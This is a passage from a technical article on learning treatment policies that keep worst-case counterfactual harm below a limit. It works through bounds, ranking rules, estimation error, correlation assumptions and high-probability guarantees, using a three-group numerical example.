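This looks much harder than the original problem, because infinitely many joint distributions fit the data, and the most harmful one could be different for each policy. But it turns out to be the same for all of them. Treatment probabilities are never negative, so raising h(x) at any x can only raise the harm rate or leave it unchanged, and nothing in the data stops all groups from being at their worst case together. The maximum is therefore the upper bound derived earlier:

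max over all compatible h of E[π(X)h(X)] = E[π(X)γ(X)].

Scauda and colleagues call a set of joint distributions with this property a product class. A restriction that links the groups would remove the property. Suppose outside evidence showed that treating everyone would harm at most 10% of the population. The three groups could not then all be at their worst case, because that would mean 18.5% of the population is harmed, and the most harmful distribution would depend on which groups the policy treats.

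With no such link, the problem is the knapsack again, with γ(x) in place of h(x). The pessimistic rule ranks people by

τ(x)/γ(x) = (μ1(x) − μ0(x)) / min(μ0(x), 1 − μ1(x))

and treats from the top until the worst-case harm reaches λ. Every quantity in the ratio comes from the margins, so a trial can supply it. Jin and Egami and Scauda and colleagues derived this optimum independently of each other.

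Treatment can harm only people who would do well without it and badly with it, so the ratio is high where few people do well without treatment or few do badly with it. In a numerical example by Scauda and colleagues, the best treatment raises the success rate from 0.15 to 0.65 in one group and from 0.55 to 0.95 in a second. The gain is larger in the first group, at 0.5 against 0.4. But treatment could harm up to 15% of the first group and only 5% of the second, so the ratios are 3.3 and 8, and the second group has priority despite its smaller gain. A limit of zero allows treatment only where γ(x) is zero, which means that nobody does well without treatment or everybody does well with it.

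The same logic applies if a treatment is already in use and the baseline is current practice. Scauda and colleagues show that the best change starts treatment only where τ(x) is positive and stops it only where τ(x) is negative. They rank both kinds of change by the same ratio, the average gain divided by the worst-case harm. Suppose everyone in some group now gets a drug under which 50% do well, although 60% would do well without it. Stopping the drug would raise the average outcome by 0.1, but it could harm up to 40% of the group, because the 40% who would do badly without the drug may all be doing well on it. The ratio is therefore 0.25. So withdrawing a drug that lowers the average outcome can rank below extending another drug to new patients.

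### A game against the least favourable harm rates

Wu and colleagues give the pessimistic rule a second interpretation. Write β† for the price of harm when γ(x) replaces h(x). The rule then solves

max over π of min over compatible h of { R(π) − β†H(π) }.

We can picture this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy, and an opponent then picks whichever harm rates that fit the data make the result worst. The reward depends only on μ0(x) and μ1(x), so the opponent cannot change it and always picks γ(x).

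The rule is therefore pessimistic only about harm. Because the benefit rate b(x) equals τ(x) + h(x) and the data determine τ(x), a higher harm rate means an equally higher benefit rate. In group B, the worst case for harm is that treatment harms 30% of people, and in that case it also helps 50%, the largest share it could help.

Wu and colleagues consider it extreme to assume the worst case, because h(x) reaches γ(x) only if there is nobody with features x who would do well with or without the treatment, or nobody who would do badly either way. In group A, the worst case means that every patient who does badly with the treatment would have recovered without it. That is hard to believe for most serious illnesses, but the trial cannot rule it out.

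### The three groups under a 10% limit

Ranked by τ/γ, the three groups come in the order A, C, B.

| Group | τ | γ | τ/γ | Reward from treating the whole group | Worst-case harm from treating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

With λ = 0.10, the pessimistic rule treats everyone in groups A and C, which uses 0.095 of the harm limit. The remaining 0.005 is enough to treat 0.005/0.09 of group B, or about 5.6%. The total gain is 0.12 + 0.015 + 0.003 = 0.138. Without the limit, the gain would be 0.195 and the worst-case harm would be 0.185.

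Ranking by τ alone would put B before C. Group A would use 0.08, the remaining 0.02 would cover 22% of B, and no one in C would be treated. The gain would be 0.133 for the same worst-case harm. Treatment helps C much less than B on average, but it also uses much less of the budget, because 95% of C do well with it.

The price of harm falls in steps as the limit rises:

| Harm limit λ | Group where the budget runs out | Price of harm β† |
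|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | A | 1.5 |
| 0.08 to 0.095 | C | 1 |
| 0.095 to 0.185 | B | 0.67 |
| 0.185 or more | None, the limit does not bind | 0 |

Not knowing h(x) can reduce the gain far more than ranking by the wrong score does. Suppose again that treatment harms a tenth of groups A and B and nobody in C. Under a 10% limit, someone who knew this could treat everyone, since the harm rate would be 0.07, and gain the full 0.195. The pessimistic rule gains 0.138 and actually harms only about 4% of the population. The difference is larger under a 5% limit, where knowing h(x) allows a gain of 0.155, while the pessimistic rule treats five eighths of group A and nobody else, for a gain of 0.075. Wu and colleagues describe this gap, which more data of the same kind will not close, as a systematic error that comes from the uncertainty about harm.

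Recording more features can help even if the policy doesn't use them. Qiu and colleagues separate the features needed to remove confounding from those a decision may depend on, because some measurements are too expensive for routine use. The same separation works for harm. Suppose the trial recorded group membership but clinics cannot observe it. The only possible policy is then to treat everyone with the same probability. The worst-case harm rate of treating everyone is still 0.185, so a 10% limit allows clinics to treat 54% of people, for a gain of 0.105. If the trial had not recorded the groups either, the worst case would be 0.245, and clinics could treat only 41%, for a gain of 0.08.

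### Estimating the rule from data

The success rates come from a finite sample, so the decision maker has to estimate the ranking and the price. Wu and colleagues give a procedure for data from a trial or an unconfounded observational study. It has the following steps for the pessimistic rule:

1. Split the sample at random into several parts of equal size.
2. For each part, fit models of μ0(x) and μ1(x) to the other parts. Use them to predict τ(x) and γ(x) for the people in the part left out.
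3. Try a grid of values for β. For each one, add up the predicted γ(x) of everyone in that part whose τ(x) − βγ(x) is positive, and divide by the number of people in the part. Keep the value of β that brings this average to λ.
4. Treat the people in that part whose predicted τ(x) − βγ(x) is positive.

Statisticians call this a plug-in rule because it puts estimates into the formula for the best policy. Sample splitting serves the same purpose here as in estimating the bounds, and it also simplifies the theory. The models can be of any kind. Wu and colleagues use probit regression, a standard model for binary outcomes, in their applications.

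For future patients, one fits the models to all the data, predicts τ(x) and γ(x) from the patients' features, and repeats the search for β among these patients, which doesn't require their outcomes. The value of β therefore depends on who is in the group. A patient could qualify for treatment at one clinic but not at another with the same limit and models, because the second clinic has more patients with a high ratio of reward to possible harm.

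Large groups cause the same difficulty here as in the theorem. In the three-group example, the average in step 3 jumps from 0.185 to 0.095 when β reaches 0.67, so no β on the grid gives 0.10. A threshold policy without a lottery must therefore use the β that gives 0.095, which lowers the reward by only 0.003. If the limit were 0.18, the threshold policy's average would still be 0.095 and its gain would be 0.135, whereas a lottery in group B would raise the gain to 0.192. Treating everyone in A and B and no one in C would also stay within that limit and gain 0.18, but no threshold on the ratio produces this policy, because C ranks above B.

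### How fast the estimated rule improves

Wu and colleagues measure the quality of an estimated policy by its utility, U(π), which is the gain in reward minus the price of the harm:

U(π) = E[π(X)(τ(X) − β\*h(X))],

where β\* is the true price. They prove their results for a conditional harm rate that the data identify, and note that the same proofs work for the pessimistic rule with γ(x) and β† in place of h(x) and β\*.

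The theorem requires the estimates of τ(x) and h(x) to converge uniformly, meaning that the largest error over all x goes to zero. For γ(x) this follows if the estimated success rates converge uniformly, because the error in the smaller of two estimates is at most the larger of their two errors. The harm rate must also change smoothly, and at a rate above zero, as β moves past its true value, and not too many people can be close to the boundary between treating and not treating. Under these conditions the estimate of β converges to its true value, the share of people whom the estimated and best policies treat differently goes to zero, and so does the loss in utility. The theorem does not guarantee the right decision for each person, since someone close to the boundary can still end up on the wrong side.

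The requirement about people near the boundary is a margin condition. Write S for the score τ(X) − βh(X) of a randomly chosen person. In its general form, the condition is

P(|S| ≤ t) ≤ C t^k

for some positive constants C and k. Wu and colleagues assume that S has a density no higher than some bound δ, which gives k = 1 and C = 2δ. This rules out groups of people with identical scores, so the theorem does not cover the three-group example.

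The condition matters because mistakes near the boundary cause little loss. Suppose the estimated scores are never off by more than 0.05 and the density is at most 2. The estimated policy can then make a wrong decision only for people whose true score lies within 0.05 of zero. These people make up at most 2 × 0.1 = 20% of the population, and each wrong decision adds at most 0.05 to the loss, so the total loss is at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the errors halve, both the share of people who could get a wrong decision and the maximum loss per mistake halve, so the bound falls to 0.0025.

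The loss therefore shrinks with the square of the estimation error. In the theorem, if a is the order of the largest error in τ(x), r is the order of the largest error in h(x) and N is the sample size, the loss in utility is of order

max(a², r², 1/N)

at most. With four continuous features and success rates that have two well-behaved derivatives, a good estimator has errors that shrink at roughly N^(−1/4), so the loss shrinks at roughly N^(−1/2). With more features both rates are slower.

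### Why the estimated rule can break the limit

A policy can have a small loss in utility and still exceed the harm limit, because U(π) subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of harm, which extra reward can offset. In the three-group example, with λ = 0.10 and a penalty of 0.67, the pessimistic optimum has a utility of 0.138 − 0.067, or about 0.072. Treating everyone has a utility of 0.195 − 0.123, also about 0.072, but its worst-case harm is 0.185. Under the conditions of Wu and colleagues, the harm rate does eventually approach λ, because the estimated policy converges to the best one. But the fast rate in their theorem applies to utility. Errors in the estimated harm rates of the people treated affect the policy's harm rate directly, without being squared.

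These errors also tend to push the true worst-case harm over the limit. Suppose a trial estimates the success rate of treatment in group C as 0.97 instead of 0.95 and gets everything else right. The estimated average effect rises to 0.07 and the estimated worst case falls to 0.03, so C moves to the top of the ranking and seems to use only 0.009 of the budget. With λ = 0.10, the rule then treats all of C, all of A and 12% of B, which gives a true worst-case harm of 0.106.

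If the trial errs by the same amount in the other direction, giving 0.93, group C drops to the bottom of the ranking and gets no treatment. The worst-case harm is then exactly 0.10, so this error does not offset the other one. A policy that selects people for low estimated harm tends to select those whose harm has been underestimated. Splitting the sample does not remove the problem, because the ranking and the budget use the same estimates of γ(x). Where μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x) are close, taking the smaller of their noisy estimates adds a further downward bias.

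The pessimistic rule can exceed the limit in the worst case and still stay within it in reality, because the true harm rate h(x) is usually well below the worst-case rate γ(x). In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the rule kept the realised harm rate near or below the limit. The ranking is less reliable in small samples. Scauda and colleagues ran simulations based on a breast cancer trial whose 987 patients were spread over many combinations of treatment and tumour type. The combinations ranked highest included only about half of the true top three or top six.

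Jin and Egami note that guarantees in policy learning usually include a statistical error term, which grows with the complexity of the policies considered. A decision maker who has promised to harm no more than 5% of people can then guarantee only that the policy will harm no more than 5% plus an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

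## What can narrow the range of possible harm?

Narrowing the range of h(x) requires either an assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related or additional data on what people do when they choose for themselves. Reanalysing the same trial cannot narrow the range, because the bounds are sharp.

### Two strong assumptions

The strongest assumption is monotonicity, which means that treatment makes nobody worse off. Then h(x) = 0 everywhere, so the harm limit never binds. Monotonicity is plausible for something people can safely ignore, such as a letter about a free health check, but not for surgery, which can kill patients who would have lived without it. Monotonicity also failed in the French job-counselling experiment, where Kallus found positive lower bounds on the share harmed.

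A second assumption is that the potential outcomes are independent among people with the same features:

Y(0) ⊥ Y(1) | X.

The harmful cell of the table is then the product of its two margins, so

h(x) = μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)).

Wu, Jiang and Luo take this assumption from work by Shen and colleagues in 2013. They think it may hold if the recorded features capture a patient's baseline health well enough. It fails if something unrecorded, such as frailty, affects both outcomes. For example, a sugar pill has no effect on a disease from which half of patients recover anyway, but the independence assumption would imply that it harms a quarter of patients and helps another quarter.

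### From correlation to harm

The cases between these two assumptions can be ordered by ρ(x), the correlation between the potential outcomes among people with the same features. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that ρ(x) determines h(x) once the success rates are known.

The correlation is the covariance of Y(0) and Y(1) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The product Y(0)Y(1) equals 1 only for people who do well either way, and their share is μ0(x) − h(x). The covariance is therefore

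μ0(x) − h(x) − μ0(x)μ1(x) = μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)) − h(x).

A binary outcome with success rate μ has standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing by the two standard deviations and solving for h(x) gives

h(x) = μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)) − ρ(x) √(μ0(x)(1 − μ0(x)) μ1(x)(1 − μ1(x))).

Harm falls in a straight line as the correlation rises. At ρ(x) = 0 the formula reduces to the one for independence.

The correlation cannot take every value between −1 and 1, because h(x) has to stay within its bounds. Write s(x) for the square root in the formula. Putting the largest and smallest possible h(x) into the formula gives the feasible range:

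−min((1 − μ0)(1 − μ1), μ0μ1)/s ≤ ρ ≤ min(μ0(1 − μ1), μ1(1 − μ0))/s,

with every term evaluated at x. The lower end is never above zero and the upper end is never below it, so zero is always feasible.

### Assuming that the correlation is not negative

Suppose a decision maker is willing to assume only that ρ(x) ≥ 0. Since h(x) falls as ρ(x) rises, harm is greatest at the smallest correlation allowed, which is zero. Independence is therefore the worst case, and the sharp upper bound is

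h(x) ≤ μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)).

Wu, Jiang and Luo point out that a rule calculated under independence is therefore also the pessimistic rule for someone who assumes only non-negative correlation. The new bound is at most (1 − τ(x))²/4. With an average effect of 0.2, this gives a maximum of 16%, compared with 40% for γ(x).

The usual argument for the assumption is that unrecorded differences between people tend to affect both outcomes in the same direction. For example, healthier patients do better with or without a drug. Li and colleagues add the example of incentive pay for teachers, whose knowledge and commitment matter with or without it.

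An unrecorded factor can also push the outcomes in opposite directions. Suppose group A consists of two equally large types of patient, and the two potential outcomes are independent within each type. The table shows two ways the types could produce the group's success rates of 0.5 and 0.8.

| | First type, success without and with treatment | Second type, success without and with treatment | Harm rate in group A | ρ |
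|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail and robust patients | 0.2 and 0.65 | 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Severe and mild disease | 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.8 and 0.65 | 0.145 | −0.225 |

In the second row, the drug works very well against the severe form of the disease, but its toxicity outweighs its benefit in the mild form, from which most patients recover anyway. The harm rate is then 14.5%, although the assumption implies that it is at most 10%. A trial that did not record the form of the disease would look the same in both cases.

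### The three groups again

The next table applies the formula to the three-group example.

| Group | Feasible ρ | Largest h with no assumption | Largest h if ρ ≥ 0 | Largest h if ρ ≥ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | −0.65 to 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.127 |
| C | −0.08 to 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Treating everyone | | 0.185 | 0.0985 | 0.082 |

Assuming ρ ≥ 0 halves the bound in groups A and B but hardly changes it in group C, where a strongly negative correlation was already impossible. Under this assumption, treating everyone harms at most 9.85% of the population, so a 10% limit no longer binds. The policy can then gain the full 0.195 in reward, compared with 0.138 for the pessimistic rule without the assumption.

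If the assumption is false, the same policy may harm 18.5%. A small error can break the limit, because the policy complies only if ρ is above about −0.009. With a correlation of −0.1 in groups A and B, and group C at its worst case, the policy would harm 11.5%.

The assumption can also change which groups have priority. The policy ranks groups by average effect divided by the largest possible harm, which previously gave the order A, C, B. With the new bound, the ratios are 3 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.11 for C, so B moves ahead of C. Under a 5% limit, the policy now treats all of A and 22% of B, for a gain of 0.133 instead of 0.075. If the assumption is wrong, this policy could harm 10% of the population.

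### Putting a number on the dependence

An expert may go further and name a minimum correlation. If ρ(x) ≥ r, where r is feasible, replacing ρ(x) with r in the correlation formula gives the upper bound. Wu, Ding and colleagues think that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for ρ(x), or at least its sign. However, no practitioner has seen both outcomes in the same patient, so this judgement has to come from understanding the disease rather than from past cases. A minimum that suits one group may be impossible in another. For example, a correlation of 0.6 is feasible in groups B and C but not in A.

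A maximum correlation can also imply a lower bound on the harm rate that is above zero, even where the average effect is positive. If ρ is at most 0.3 in group A, treatment must harm at least 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 4% of the group. The lower bound falls to zero only when the maximum reaches the top of the feasible range. Wu, Ding and colleagues show that, for a treatment with a positive average effect, the top of the range is one divided by the square root of the odds ratio between treatment and outcome. A treatment that barely changes the odds of success must therefore harm somebody unless the two potential outcomes are almost perfectly correlated.

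They applied the formula to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the pulmonary artery. After adjustment for recorded features, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by an estimated 5.5 percentage points. The basic bounds put the share of patients it would harm, if everyone had it, between 7.4% and 29.0%. Assuming a non-negative correlation reduced the upper bound to 20.7%. The range is still wide, and it is valid only if the recorded features account for why doctors chose the procedure.

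One can also describe the dependence by an odds ratio, θ. It compares two groups, people who would do well without treatment and people who would do badly without it, and divides the first group's odds of doing well with treatment by the second group's. In terms of the four cells,

θ = (μ0 − h)(1 − μ1 − h) / (h(τ + h)).

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation for h:

(θ − 1)h² + (1 + (θ − 1)τ)h − μ0(1 − μ1) = 0.

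For θ > 1, the harm rate h is the positive root. At θ = 1, the equation gives h = μ0(1 − μ1), the value under independence, and h approaches γ as θ approaches zero. If θ = 2 in all three groups, treating everyone harms about 7.6% of the population. If θ is only known to be at least 2 in each group, that percentage is the upper bound.

Wu, Ding and colleagues prove that the odds ratio θ is above 1 exactly when the correlation ρ is positive, if no cell is empty. Assuming that θ is above 1 is therefore plausible for the same reason as assuming a positive correlation, and it is wrong in the same cases, such as the severe and mild forms of disease in group A. The odds ratio has the practical advantage that every positive value is feasible at every x, so one value can apply to the whole population, but the correlation gives a simpler formula.

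### Learning a policy under non-negative correlation

Li and colleagues built a learning method on the assumption that ρ(x) ≥ 0. Their counterfactual no-harm criterion requires that

E[π(X)μ0(X)(1 − μ1(X))] ≤ λ.

Despite its name, the criterion allows some harm, and they acknowledge that their method cannot produce a policy that harms nobody.

To estimate the left-hand side for a given policy, they compute a term for each person in the data and take the average. With e(x) for the chance of having received treatment, the term is

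π(X)[μ0(X) + (1 − T)(Y − μ0(X))/(1 − e(X))] − π(X)μ0(X)[μ1(X) + T(Y − μ1(X))/e(X)].

Each square bracket is a model's prediction with the same kind of correction as in Kallus's estimator. Because the bound is a product, we don't need to determine which of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x) is smaller, as we do with γ(x). But the μ0(X) in front of the second bracket is not corrected, so the theorem that justifies the usual confidence intervals requires a parametric model for μ0(x), meaning a formula with a fixed number of unknown coefficients. Wu, Ding and colleagues later used a version that corrects both factors, which allows flexible machine-learning models for both success rates.

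The learning step searches a family of policies π(x; θ), where θ now stands for adjustable parameters. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated harm bound is at most λ. Li and colleagues prove that, for families that satisfy smoothness and convexity conditions, the reward approaches the best achievable under the criterion at a rate of 1/√n. For a wider class of policies, they prove convergence but do not establish a rate.

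They tested the method on two datasets. IHDP, from a programme of specialist home visits for infants, has 672 children, and JOBS, from a job-training programme, has 2,570 people. They simulated both potential outcomes from the recorded features. In the simulated data, treatment would harm 65 children and 252 jobseekers, and they set the limit at a fifth of these, or 13 and 50 people. The table gives averages over 100 runs with no cost of treatment. Extra good outcomes are counted relative to treating nobody.

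| Policy | IHDP: extra good outcomes | IHDP: people harmed (limit 13) | JOBS: extra good outcomes | JOBS: people harmed (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 158 | 19.1 | 584 | 113.7 |
| Limit based on μ0(1 − μ1) | 84 | 10.3 | 237 | 43.2 |
| Limit based on min(μ0, 1 − μ1) | 49 | 6.0 | 114 | 16.8 |

Both constrained policies stayed within the limit on average. The policy using the tighter bound kept much more of the gain, but still lost nearly half of it in IHDP and about 60% in JOBS.

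The experiments also used a reward that ignores the outcomes of untreated people. An advertiser might use such a reward if it earns money only when someone sees an advertisement and then buys. Maximising that reward harmed almost everyone who could be harmed (64 of the 65 and 251 of the 252).

These results show how the method performs when its assumption is true. The simulation gave each potential outcome its own noise term, which makes the two outcomes independent given the features. It did not include negatively correlated outcomes, for which the policy could exceed the limit.

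### What people choose for themselves

Data on people's own choices can narrow the range without any assumption about the correlation. Tian and Pearl derived the resulting bounds in 2000, and *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) explains them with a simple case. In a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Either the drug does nothing, or it saves some patients and kills as many others. Suppose a survey finds that everyone survives when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug did nothing, 10% would die whatever they chose. So the drug must save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and the patients must be choosing correctly.

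The general method treats a person's own choice as another feature. The survey shows how people who choose the drug fare with it and how people who avoid it fare without it. The trial shows how the whole population fares under each option. Subtraction gives the two missing rates: how the choosers would fare without the drug and how the avoiders would fare with it.

In Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49% of men survive with the drug in the trial and 21% without it, a gain of 28 points. In the survey, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% of choosers and 70% of avoiders survive. The avoiders who survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so no chooser would survive without it. Likewise, the choosers who survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so no avoider would survive with it.

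The trial results for women are almost the same, 48.9% and 21%, and again 70% choose the drug. But only 27% of the women who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

| | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
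| Women who choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Giving the drug to all men would save 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and kill 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Giving it to all women would save about 28% and kill none.

The harm rates are exact because every row has a success rate of 0 or 1, which is very unusual. Scauda and colleagues note that data rarely identify harm exactly. Dawid and Senn (2023) make the same objection in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, but accept that the extra data can narrow the range. In general, one applies the basic bounds to choosers and avoiders separately, then averages them, weighting each group by its share of the population. This gives the bounds of Tian and Pearl.

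The survey helps only if people who choose the drug and people who avoid it differ in ways that affect their outcomes, so it does not need to be free of confounding. The method requires that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a person's outcome under the drug be the same whether they chose it or a trial assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that both conditions can fail in practice. Trials recruit by strict health criteria and ask for consent, and taking part can change what patients expect and how they respond.

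### A weaker form of monotonicity

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, use less extreme survey figures in this example. Again, 70% choose the drug, but 40% of the choosers and 47% of the avoiders recover. By subtraction, 10% of the choosers would recover without the drug and 70% of the avoiders would recover with it. The trial alone puts the harm rate between 0 and 0.21. Adding the survey lowers the upper bound to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16.

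They then assume that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, which is called stochastic monotonicity. Treatment can still harm people through bad luck, because in their models an outcome can still depend partly on chance even after every hidden cause is fixed. The two potential outcomes are independent given those causes, so if someone's chance of a good outcome is 50% with or without treatment, there is a 25% probability that they would do well without it and badly with it.

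The extra assumption lowers the upper bound on the harm rate in the example from 0.16 to 0.115, which can settle a decision. If harm has a weight of 2 and the average gain is 0.28, the drug is worth giving when the harm rate is below 0.14. Adding the assumption shows that the rate is that low, which the trial does not show with or without the survey.

Applied to trial data within a group that shares the same features, their theorem gives

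h(x) ≤ μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x))/(1 − τ(x)).

The worst case is a group in which treatment is certain to rescue a share τ(x) of people and leaves everyone else's chances unchanged. In the three-group example, treating everyone could then harm at most 12.8% of the population. The assumption is reasonable for a treatment with no serious side effects, but it fails for the mild form of disease in group A, where treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.65.

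### Which assumptions can data refute?

A trial refutes both forms of monotonicity if the average effect is negative at some x. Adding a survey makes the test stricter, because the average effect must then be non-negative among both choosers and avoiders. Equivalently, the success rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the trial's success rates without and with treatment. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the data for women pass, with 39.9% surviving under their own choices, but the data for men fail because 70% survive under their own choices and only 49% survive with the drug in the trial. Watson and Beckers prove that the condition is the same for stochastic monotonicity, so data that pass the test cannot show which form is true unless they are extreme enough to prove that nobody is harmed.

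A trial cannot refute independence or non-negative correlation, since a correlation of zero fits any pair of success rates. It can rule out a claimed minimum correlation only if that minimum is above the feasible range, as 0.6 is in group A. It cannot rule out any positive odds ratio.

A survey can sometimes reveal that an assumption is wrong when the trial alone gives no sign of it. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, assuming a non-negative correlation would limit the harm rate to 0.21 × 0.51, or 10.7%. The survey shows that the rate is 21%, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5.

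## What does it mean to stay under the harm limit with high probability?

A policy learned from one finite dataset can exceed the harm limit by bad luck, as it did when a trial overestimated the success rate in group C. Methods for harm control are therefore often designed to keep the harm rate below λ "with high probability". This phrase can mean several things, depending on what is random.

### Four guarantees

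Write D for the dataset and π̂ for the policy learned from it.

| Guarantee | Condition | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Population | E[π(X)γ(X)] ≤ λ | Nothing |
| Per dataset | P(H(π̂) > λ) ≤ α | The dataset, and through it the policy |
| Average | P(π̂ treats the next person and harms them) ≤ α | The dataset and the next person |
| Posterior | P(H(π̂) > λ, given D) ≤ α | The unknown harm rate, described by a prior and updated with the data |

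The population guarantee requires a fixed policy's worst-case harm rate, averaged over everyone's features, to be within the limit. This rate is a single number, so the policy either meets the limit or doesn't. The pessimistic rule meets this guarantee when the success rates are known, and Scauda and colleagues state their limit in the same form.

The per-dataset guarantee means that if we ran the same trial many times and learned a policy from each run, at most a share α of those policies would break the limit. Ek and Zachariah certify treatment allocations in this sense, but for treatment risk rather than the harm rate.

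The average guarantee adds the next person to what is random. Once the dataset is fixed, that person's chance of harm is H(π̂), so the guarantee amounts to

E[H(π̂)] ≤ α,

where the average runs over datasets. Here α does the job that λ does elsewhere, because it limits harm itself and not the chance of breaking a limit. The conformal policy learning of Jin and Egami gives a guarantee of this kind.

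The posterior guarantee takes the data as given. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the decision maker's beliefs about the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to a posterior. It does not bound how often the policy would break the limit if the trial were repeated in the same population. But if the prior correctly described how populations vary, someone who always kept the posterior probability of breaking the limit below α would break it in at most a share α of cases overall.

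None of the four puts a limit on the number of people harmed in a particular clinic. If a clinic applies a policy with a harm rate of exactly 5% to 100 people, there is about a 38% chance that more than five of them will be harmed.

### An average can hide frequent breaches

A guarantee that the harm rate averages at most 0.05 across trials allows very different distributions of that rate. The learned policy might harm half the population after 10% of trials and nobody after the rest. It might also have a harm rate of 0.051 after 98% of trials and zero after the other 2%. The average is then just under 0.05, but almost every trial produces a policy that exceeds the limit.

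The same thing can happen in the three-group example. Suppose every group is at its worst case and the limit is 0.10. To be careful, the decision maker aims for an estimated harm rate of 0.096. The true success rate of treatment in group C is 0.95, but the estimate is 0.97 in half of all trials and 0.93 in the other half.

| Estimate for group C | Who gets treatment | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
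| 0.97 | All of A and C, 8% of B | 0.102 |
| 0.93 | All of A, 18% of B | 0.096 |

The average is 0.099, so the average guarantee holds at 0.10, yet half of the trials produce a policy that breaks the limit.

Markov's inequality gives the best general bound on how often this can happen. A quantity that is never negative cannot be large too often without raising its average, so

P(H(π̂) ≥ λ) ≤ E[H(π̂)]/λ.

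If the average equals the limit, the right-hand side is 1 and the inequality is uninformative. With an average of 0.05, the inequality allows the harm rate to reach 0.10 on half of all datasets. We can conclude from the average alone that the harm rate exceeds a limit of 0.05 on at most 5% of datasets only if the average is 0.0025 or less, a twentieth of the limit.

Bounding the average harm rate from the per-dataset guarantee is easier than the reverse. If a policy meets the per-dataset guarantee, its harm rate is at most λ on a share 1 − α of datasets and at most 1 on the rest, so the average is at most (1 − α)λ + α. With λ and α both at 0.05, the bound is 0.0975.

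Which guarantee is more useful depends on who needs it. An agency that approves many policies, each learned from its own trial and used on a similar number of people, may care most about the average, because it determines the expected total number of people harmed. A hospital that learns one policy and uses it for years has no other policies to offset a bad one, so it has more reason to want the per-dataset guarantee.

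### From an estimate to a per-dataset guarantee

One way to get a per-dataset guarantee is to require an upper confidence limit for the worst-case harm, not just the estimate, to be below λ. Li and colleagues' estimator gives such limits in large samples, but the usual calculation is for a policy chosen in advance. If the policy was chosen because its estimated harm was low, we need either a stricter calculation or a second sample that wasn't used to choose it.

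Suppose that a first trial suggests treating everyone in groups A and C, and that a second trial tests this policy. In both groups the worst case is 1 − μ1, so we can estimate the worst-case harm by the share of the treatment arm who belong to A or C and do badly. If that share is 9.5% among 1,000 treated people, its standard error is about 0.0093. The one-sided 95% upper limit is then

0.095 + 1.645 × 0.0093 ≈ 0.110,

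which is above a limit of 0.10. The policy does comply in the population, but proving it from an estimate of 9.5% would take about 9,300 treated people.

Treating only group A would pass the test with the same 1,000 people, because an estimate of 0.08 has an upper limit of about 0.094, but the reward gained would fall from 0.135 to 0.12. If the hospital treats nobody when the test fails, the procedure deploys a policy whose worst-case harm exceeds the limit on at most about 5% of datasets. Testing many policies on the same sample and keeping the best would weaken this guarantee, unless the confidence limits allow for the number of tests.

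### The conservative rule

The probability in Wu, Jiang and Luo's guarantee comes from a different source. They consider the pessimistic rule too cautious, and the May 2025 version of their paper offers a "conservative" alternative, one of its three strategies for an unidentified harm rate. The abstract of the October 2025 revision mentions two strategies but does not name them.

The rule starts from the distribution of γ(X) across the population. Let q be its (1 − α) quantile, so that γ(x) is at most q for at least a share 1 − α of people. The rule then caps everyone's worst case at q and solves

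maximise R(π) subject to E[π(X) min(q, γ(X))] ≤ λ.

Wu, Jiang and Luo suggest setting α to 0.05 or 0.10. They reason that γ(X) is at most q with probability 1 − α, so the constraint keeps the true harm rate below λ with probability at least 1 − α.

This does not follow. The probability in the premise comes from drawing a person at random, but the harm rate of a fixed policy is an average over all people, so it does not vary with the draw. The premise also leaves out the people with the highest worst-case harm, who may account for much of the average.

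The three-group example is a counterexample. Groups A and C make up 70% of the population and have worst cases of at most 0.2, so with α = 0.3 the quantile is 0.2. The cap lowers group B's figure from 0.3 to 0.2 and does not change the others.

| Group | Share | γ | Capped γ | Worst-case harm from treating the whole group | Harm after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
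| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| C | 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Everyone | | | | 0.185 | 0.155 |

If λ = 0.155, the conservative rule treats everyone. If the groups are at their worst case, which no trial can rule out, the harm rate is 0.185. The success rates in this example are known exactly, so there is no sampling error, and the policy then breaks the limit with probability 1, not 0.3.

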